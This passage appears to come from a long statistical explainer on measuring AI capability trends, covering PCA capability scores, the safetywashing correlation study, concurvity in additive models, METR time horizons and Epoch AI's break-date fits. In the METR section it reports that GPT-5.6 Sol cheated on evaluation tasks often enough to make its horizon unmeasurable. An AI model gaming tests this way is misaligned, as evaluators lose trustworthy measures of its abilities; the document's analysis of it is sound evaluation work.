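Each quartile's regression also assumes that a factor has the same effect on every model in the group, so its uncertainty intervals reflect the number of runs (at least 110,000 per quartile), not the number of models. If the true effect of goal conflict varied between models with a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds, the average effect for six models would have a standard error of 0.33. An estimate that goal conflict doubles the odds would then have a 95% interval of 1.05 to 3.8 times, however many runs there were.

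### A curve with variation between models

A smooth curve could replace the quartiles. If s is the effect of goal conflict on one model, in log-odds, the analyst can write

s = f(capability) + u

where f is a penalised spline and u is that model's own deviation, with variance τ². The analyst first estimates s for each model and then fits f, giving each model a weight of 1/(SE² + τ²), where SE is the standard error of its estimate. More runs shrink SE but not τ², so a heavily tested model cannot dominate the fit. The curve also has no boundaries, so a small change in Haiku 4.5's capability would change the fit only slightly.

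Järviniemi and colleagues describe a similar improvement for the environments, treating a model's sensitivity in each environment as a random draw around its general sensitivity. A large sample from one environment would then correctly count as a single data point. They didn't use this method because it would need many more than 11 environments to give precise answers. A curve through 23 models would also be imprecise. Adding an intercept for each developer would make it more so, because Google's three models and Meta's three each occupy a single quartile.

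### How to build a capability score

Fitting a curve requires a number for each model instead of a quartile. Analysts usually get this number from principal component analysis (PCA). They start with a table of each model's benchmark scores and rescale each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. PCA then finds the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most between models, subject to the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and a model's value on it is its capability score.

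The more strongly benchmarks correlate, the more of the variance in their scores the first principal component explains. If every pair of k benchmarks has the same correlation r, its share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used this component as a capability score for 12 benchmarks, which had an average correlation of 0.675 among chat models. The formula gives 70% for that average, and the actual share was 70.8%. A high share therefore shows that models good at one benchmark tend to be good at the others, but not that a single underlying ability causes this.

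Ruan and colleagues applied PCA to 77 base models (models without post-training) from 21 families. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three about 97%. Within a family, the scores rise almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but some families get more capability than others from the same compute.

A capability score can align model families that a compute axis cannot. If an outcome depends only on capability, two families of unequal efficiency fall on one curve when plotted against the score. They form separate trends when plotted against compute, and pooling them can create a bend. *Safetywashing* reports nearly equal scores for the base models Falcon 180B (2.75) and Yi 34B (2.74), although Falcon has five times as many parameters. But if two families differ because one developer did more safety training, no capability axis will align them.

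Ruan and colleagues tested the idea by fitting curves to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and predicting the other 30. They chose four BIG-Bench tasks that earlier researchers had labelled emergent, and lowered the cutoff for the two arithmetic tasks. Capability scores predicted the stronger models much better than compute did, and the jumps looked like smooth S-curves. Part of this smoothness comes from the method, which weights the three components separately for each task to make an S-curve fit well. The predictions for held-out models are therefore better evidence than the shape of the fitted curve.

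### Errors and units

A capability score is an estimate, and errors in it that are unrelated to true capability flatten a trend, as errors in compute do. With 12 benchmarks and an average correlation of 0.675, the standard formula gives a test reliability of 0.96, so such errors would flatten a slope by only about 4%. Systematic errors are a bigger worry. Ruan and colleagues note that their method doesn't account for benchmark questions leaking into the training data, which would raise a model's score and move it to the right. Post-training also changes scores, and can change the order of models. The base version of Qwen1.5 72B scores higher than the base version of the 32B model (2.14 against 1.91), but the 72B chat version scores lower than the 32B chat version (0.76 against 0.93).

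The units of the score are arbitrary, so a bend on this axis may come from the score itself. Suppose that two scores rank the same five models in the same order, but that score B relies on benchmarks that the strongest models have nearly completed, which bunches those models together:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score B | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
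| Outcome (%) | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Gain per unit of A | | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gain per unit of B | | 5 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 12.5 |

The trend is straight when plotted against score A and accelerates when plotted against score B. Both plots are valid because there is no standard for how far apart two models should be on a capability scale. Quartiles avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the models, but for the same reason, a straight line across quartiles doesn't show that the trend is linear in capability. A reversal in the trend's direction would still appear under any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order.

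Ruan and colleagues make the units easier to interpret by converting each score to the compute that the Llama-2 family would have needed to reach it. A straight line then means a constant gain for each tenfold increase in Llama-2 compute. The conversion is a linear rescaling, so it neither creates nor removes a bend relative to the original score. It is based on three models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the positions of models much stronger than Llama-2 70B are extrapolated.

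### Outcomes that resemble the benchmarks

If an outcome is part of the capability score, it will correlate with the score by construction. An equal-weight average of eight unrelated benchmarks has a correlation of 0.35 with each of them. Ruan and colleagues include TruthfulQA in their score, so an evaluator studying truthfulness would have to remove it first. The evaluator may also need to remove benchmarks that test related skills. Ruan and colleagues left out GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before predicting the arithmetic tasks, because solving those problems may require the same arithmetic.

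Ren and colleagues measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. They computed Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the models, for 26 chat models, of which 21 had a compute estimate. They scored every outcome so that higher means safer:

| Outcome | Correlation with capability (%) | Correlation with compute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising moral norms (ETHICS) | 82.2 | 81.6 |
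| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4 | −15.2 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8 | −22.5 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8 | −66.8 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5 | −91.1 |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues conclude that benchmarks such as TruthfulQA largely measure general capability, which lets a developer present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety. They call this safetywashing. The correlation alone can't prove that truthfulness and capability are the same thing, since truthfulness could be a separate property that developers improved over the same period. But because the two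 are correlated, a rising curve of TruthfulQA scores against capability is weak evidence of progress on safety in particular.

The correlation also depends on the scoring rule. When models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA instead of choosing from a list, the correlation was 33% if the score counted only truthfulness and 73% if answers also had to be informative. A model can be perfectly truthful by declining to comment, which takes little capability.

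A strong relation can have a weak rank correlation if it changes direction. The five scores in the worked example (50, 44, 40, 46 and 55%) fall and then rise, and their Spearman correlation with size is only 0.3. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low, so a U-shaped trend could easily look like no trend in their tables. The jailbreak correlations are also imprecise. Even if the 26 models were independent, the 95% interval around −31% would run from about −63% to +8%, and eight of them belong to the Qwen1.5 family, so they are probably not independent.

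### Concurvity

Putting several covariates in one GAM may not remove the need to choose an axis, because newer models tend to be larger and more capable, and to have had more safety training. The result is concurvity, as with model size and task completion in the persuasion data, except that a curve in one covariate may now be close to a sum of curves in several others. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) distinguishes concurvity from multicollinearity, which is the same problem for straight lines.

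The precision lost when covariates are correlated is easiest to calculate for straight-line fits. If two covariates have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated slope is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At r = 0.9 the factor is about 5.3, so 40 models estimate each slope about as precisely as eight would with uncorrelated covariates. Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 96.5% between capability and compute among base models. A Pearson correlation that high would multiply the variance by 14.5 and make the standard errors nearly four times as large.

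With curves, a bend can also move from one covariate to another. Suppose that a developer releases five models, each ten times the size of the last, at growing intervals:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (tenfold steps) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Release date (months) | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Outcome (%) | 41 | 44 | 49 | 56 | 65 |

The outcome equals 40 plus the square of the size step, an accelerating effect of size. It also equals 40 plus the number of months, a steady effect of date. Any mixture of the two, such as half of each, fits equally well. A GAM penalizes curvature, so it will fit a straight line for date and no effect of size. If size was the real cause, the GAM will have attributed the accelerating effect to date, which had no effect.

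Attribution can still fail in a real panel, where the covariates are not perfect functions of each other. *Spike-and-Slab Priors for Function Selection in Structured Additive Regression Models* (2011) describes simulations in which two related covariates both had real effects, but the estimated probability that one of them belonged in the model fell sharply in noisy data with intermediate concurvity. However, in a similar simulation, *Penalized Likelihood and Bayesian Function Selection in Regression Models* (2013) found that error clearly rose with concurvity for only one of the methods compared.

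No setting of λ fixes this. In the example, every way of dividing the effect between size and date gives the same fitted values, residuals and cross-validation error. Only the penalty differs, and it is lowest for the straightest division, whether or not that division is correct. If size and date rose together in a straight line, even the penalty could not distinguish the divisions, because straight lines have zero penalty. *Additive Models with Trend Filtering* (2017) cites a 1989 proof that the separate curves in a model with quadratic penalties are unique provided there is no concurvity. A newer penalty, which *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* credits to Siems and colleagues, discourages correlation between the fitted curves. It can make the estimates more stable, but it too imposes a preference about how to divide the effect without adding evidence.

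To diagnose concurvity, the analyst can predict each covariate's fitted curve from smooth functions of the other covariates. The mgcv package has a function for this, which returns a value between 0 (no concurvity) and 1 (complete concurvity). The analyst can also fit each covariate alone and then all of them together. If the bend in the capability curve disappears when release date is added, and the bend in the release date curve disappears when capability is added, the data can't show which effect is nonlinear. Neither check can detect an unrecorded covariate, as the amount of safety training often is. Its effect will appear in the curves for the recorded covariates.

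Järviniemi and colleagues avoided the problem for their 12 factors by setting them independently, which keeps the correlations between them close to zero. An evaluator can't do that with existing models, but can look for ones that break the usual pattern, such as recent small models, old large ones, or versions of one base model with different amounts of safety training.

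## METR time horizons: detecting acceleration over release dates

Järviniemi and colleagues sorted their models by time horizon, METR's estimate of how long a task each model can complete. Time horizons also form a trend when plotted against release date. If that trend bends upward, capabilities are growing at an increasing rate, and evaluators have less time to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024, but the size and shape of the change depend heavily on a few recent models.

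### From task success to a time horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times sets each task's length. Where METR has no reliable times, it mainly uses expert estimates. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-curve to the results:

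p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, as before, and p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. Both horizons measure task difficulty by how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model can work alone.

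METR plots the logarithm of h against release date. If

log₂ h = a + date/D

the horizon doubles every D days. A straight line therefore means a constant doubling time, and an upward bend means a shrinking one.

### The fitting window as a smoothing choice

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) published doubling times for three fitting windows, using its old suite of 170 tasks and the new one of 228:

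| Models released | Doubling time, old suite (days) | Doubling time, new suite (days) | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17 times |

The start date works like the span in LOESS. A line fitted from 2024 gives full weight to the models released since then and none to the rest. A shorter window reveals a recent change of pace sooner but is more sensitive to noise. If releases are evenly spaced, halving the window multiplies the variance of the slope by eight, because it halves both the number of models and the range of dates they cover.

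A steady acceleration would make doubling times shrink as the window shortens, but so would a single break in the trend or one unusually strong model at the end. The windows share their most recent models, so their estimates aren't independent.

METR gives no interval for the trend since 2024. Its intervals for the longer windows come from resampling tasks and attempts, so they show how much the trend might change with different tasks but leave out chance differences between models. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that the new figures confirm a speed-up, but acknowledges that METR's first hint of one rested on six data points.

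Changing the task suite alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. Time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, making the fitted trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

The vertical axis may also distort the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses a spline to convert human time into difficulty for AI models. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but is close to linear in log time elsewhere. If models improved steadily, their horizon would therefore rise quickly from 3 to 30 minutes and then more slowly. Frontier models crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the apparent speed-up may come from the tasks rather than from faster progress. But the horizon kept growing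 fast afterwards, doubling about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes, November 2025).

### Assumptions behind each horizon

In March 2026, METR removed an unintended penalty on β² from its fits. The penalty had made every S-curve too shallow. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon too long. For weak models, the penalty tended to shorten the horizon. Together, these errors made the trend across models too steep. Removing the penalty lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. The doubling times in the table predate the correction.

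METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, then tested other choices on Claude Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to them:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

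Giving the model perfect marks on short tasks lowers its horizon by a quarter. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Excluding public tasks removes a few optimisation problems on which this model did especially well.

Errors in task lengths flatten the fitted slope, as errors in training compute did in the persuasion data. Here, the flatter slope lengthens the estimated 50% horizon of the strongest models. METR found that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. It had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Its adjustment for these errors is an extrapolation, and METR could not rule out a reduction in these horizons of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

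METR also replaced the logistic curve with a monotone spline, LOESS and several other curves. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods. Cross-validation that left out whole families of related tasks didn't settle the choice. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best, and LOESS did about as well as the standard fit.

### The ceiling and the last point

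No task in the suite lasts more than 30 hours, and few last more than 16. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, the data no longer show the task length at which its success rate drops to half. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the model's position above the earlier trend might be real or a statistical artefact. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

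METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, its usual rule, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. R&D World reports that discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that discarding them also removed data from some of the most informative tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

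An uncertain model at the end of the record can change the whole trend. Imagine eleven models released 73 days apart, whose horizons double exactly every 120 days and reach 11.3 hours with the last one. The table shows what happens when only the last horizon changes:

| Last model's horizon | Doubling time from a straight line (days) | Doubling time at the end of a parabola (days) |
|---|---|---|
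| 11.3 hours | 120 | 120 |
| 71 hours | 100 | 61 |
| 270 hours | 89 | 45 |

The way one model's cheating is scored could thus make a steady trend look like it is accelerating. The parabola is affected more because its slope at the end depends mostly on the last few points, and a lightly penalised spline behaves similarly. Weighting each horizon by its precision reduces the effect. The interval for the 71-hour estimate is so wide that, if sampling error were the only noise, the estimate would get about a twentieth of the weight of Opus 4.5's. For a model beyond the suite's range, the analyst can also record the horizon as "at least 16 hours" rather than as a point estimate.

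### Epoch AI's search for a break date

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has a different ceiling because it combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. Epoch fitted their scores with two straight segments that meet at a break date τ:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the break and b + c after it. Epoch tried 5,000 dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the range, fitted a, b and c by least squares for each, and kept the date with the smallest RSS, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, nearly 90% faster. In bootstrap samples, the 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes was 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

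Epoch compared the segments only with a straight line. The table adds a parabola fitted to the same 17 published scores. Lower values of the AIC and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are better, and the BIC penalises extra parameters more.

| Trend | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Parabola | 3 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| Two segments | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

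Epoch converts the segments' AIC lead of 5.2 over the line into an evidence ratio of 13.5. But the ordinary AIC favors complex models too strongly when data are few. With the standard small-sample correction, the lead falls to 1.6 and the ratio to about 2. The segments' lead over the parabola falls to less than 0.5. The parabola describes a gradual acceleration, from about 6 points a year in late 2021 to 16 in late 2025.

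Searching for the break date also invalidates the ordinary significance test, which assumes that the date was fixed in advance. Trying thousands of dates and keeping the best makes it more likely that noise alone will produce a convincing bend. And if the true trend is straight, there is no break date to estimate, so the standard theory behind the test doesn't apply. If errors are independent and release dates are spaced like those of Epoch's 17 models, a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate would find a break in a straight trend roughly one time in five. The p-value for the April 2024 break is 0.007 if the date is treated as known, but about 0.04 after allowing for the search.

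An analyst can make this allowance by simulating many datasets from the fitted straight line, repeating the whole search on each, and counting how often the fit improves as much as it did in the real data. Epoch instead bootstrapped the observed scores, which already contain the bend, and the segments had a better AIC than the line in 90% of the samples. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one or two models, but it doesn't show how often a straight trend would produce the same result.

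The period before the break is also poorly measured. Only six of the 17 models precede it, and four of those came out within about three months in 2021 and 2022. The record rose by 14.6 points in those three months, then by only 8 over the next two years, so the first segment averages a period of fast growth and a period of slow growth. Epoch says its conclusions hold without the pre-2023 models, but that leaves only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus before the break.

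### Break, gradual bend or step

A break implies that two straight trends meet at a corner, but a corner is hard to see in scattered data. If the slope changes from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in the middle of a four-year record, the closest parabola misses the corner by about 1.3 points and is usually within half a point elsewhere. These differences are smaller than the scatter of the record-setting models around Epoch's segments, which is about 3 points. Epoch AI acknowledges in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break.

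Estimated break dates are unstable even for one benchmark. Epoch's fit to METR's time horizons put a 40% acceleration in October 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that two segments fitted the horizons better than a single line. Across repeated fits that each left out a fifth of the models, the median break date was in April 2024, but 5% of the dates fell at or before the start of 2023.

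The post treats the timing as a puzzle because OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering), only in September 2024. A sudden jump in the index could explain the timing. If the index rose by 8 points a year, jumped by 3 points when reasoning models arrived and then rose by 16 points a year, the two trend lines would cross four and a half months before the jump. When the fitted segments have to meet, the corner between them will tend to fall near that crossing. Epoch's data are consistent with this explanation, since moving the break to the day of o1-preview's release raises the RSS only from 138 to 159, compared with 237 for a straight line.

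Later data are the best way to tell the shapes apart. After a break, the trend should continue straight at the new slope, while a gradual bend should keep steepening. A curve that has been fitted to noise should predict new models worse than the straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to eight curves, including a straight line, two segments, a parabola, an exponential and a hyperbola. For each of four measures, it fitted the curves to early models, predicted the next six months, then added one more model and repeated.

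Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on three measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allow both a step and a change of slope, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the line for non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The split also benefits from hindsight, since analysts knew by 2026 that reasoning models had mattered.

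The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts at working code, showed no acceleration. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect most breaks. But the result also fits Epoch's suggestion that progress sped up mainly on tasks whose answers a computer can check, because developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on those tasks.

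The agreement between Epoch's index and METR's horizons is weaker evidence than it seems. *General capability and capabilities generally* argues that both may share a measurement artefact, since the choice of benchmarks depends partly on what current models can do. Both measures also score many of the same models, so a peculiarity of those models would affect both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) offers some reassurance that METR's software tasks are not an outlier, because it found horizons for science questions and mathematics contests doubling every two to six months. However, the science and mathematics tasks, like the software tasks, have answers that are easy to check.

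### Record-setting models

Epoch's 17 models and the ones METR uses for its trend are those that set a record on release. This focuses the analysis on the frontier, but a model is more likely to set a record if measurement error raises its score. Suppose that all models have the same true score and that measurement errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. The higher of two scores will then be 1.7 points too high on average, and the highest of ten will be 4.6 points too high. If developers release more models each year, the record will rise faster even without extra progress.

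More frequent releases also give later years more data points, and so more weight in the fit. Epoch's 2026 report checked for both problems by repeating the analysis with all main numbered releases from three developers, and with a daily series that connects successive records by straight lines. The conclusions held, although a daily series adds no independent data.

Coverage is also uneven. METR has limited capacity and published no horizon for some notable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When it moved to the new suite, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

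Successive releases are not independent, because many build on the same base model or training methods. If neighbouring models' deviations from the trend have a correlation of 0.5 that fades with distance, the variance of the estimated slope roughly triples, and 17 models provide about as much information as six independent ones. Correlated deviations also stay above or below the trend for several releases at a time, which looks like a bend. Leave-one-out cross-validation is as unreliable here as it is within model families, so Epoch's practice of predicting all later models is safer.

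### Estimates from November 2026

METR's newest claim of acceleration concerns a single developer, Anthropic. After 11 weeks with the company's internal data, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the analysts chose October 2025 by looking at the scores, the true uncertainty is larger. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that METR's estimate for the overall speed-up was wider, at 1.3 to 3 times. The public version of METR's report omits much of the evidence about the cause.

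The choice of models also affects this conclusion. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could support a single step at Claude Mythos with no change of slope. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that reading hard to sustain. The earlier rate in this comparison covers March 2024 to October 2025, which Epoch had already found to be faster than the years before. Fitting straight segments to a gradual bend could also produce two accelerations within two years, although the two findings rest on different sets of models.

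On 20 November, METR addressed the ceiling with a larger set of tasks. The title of its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update includes much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

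Critics doubt that the trend describes ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's plot had predicted. Four months is a short window, and OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, so both trends could be accurate for the work they measure.
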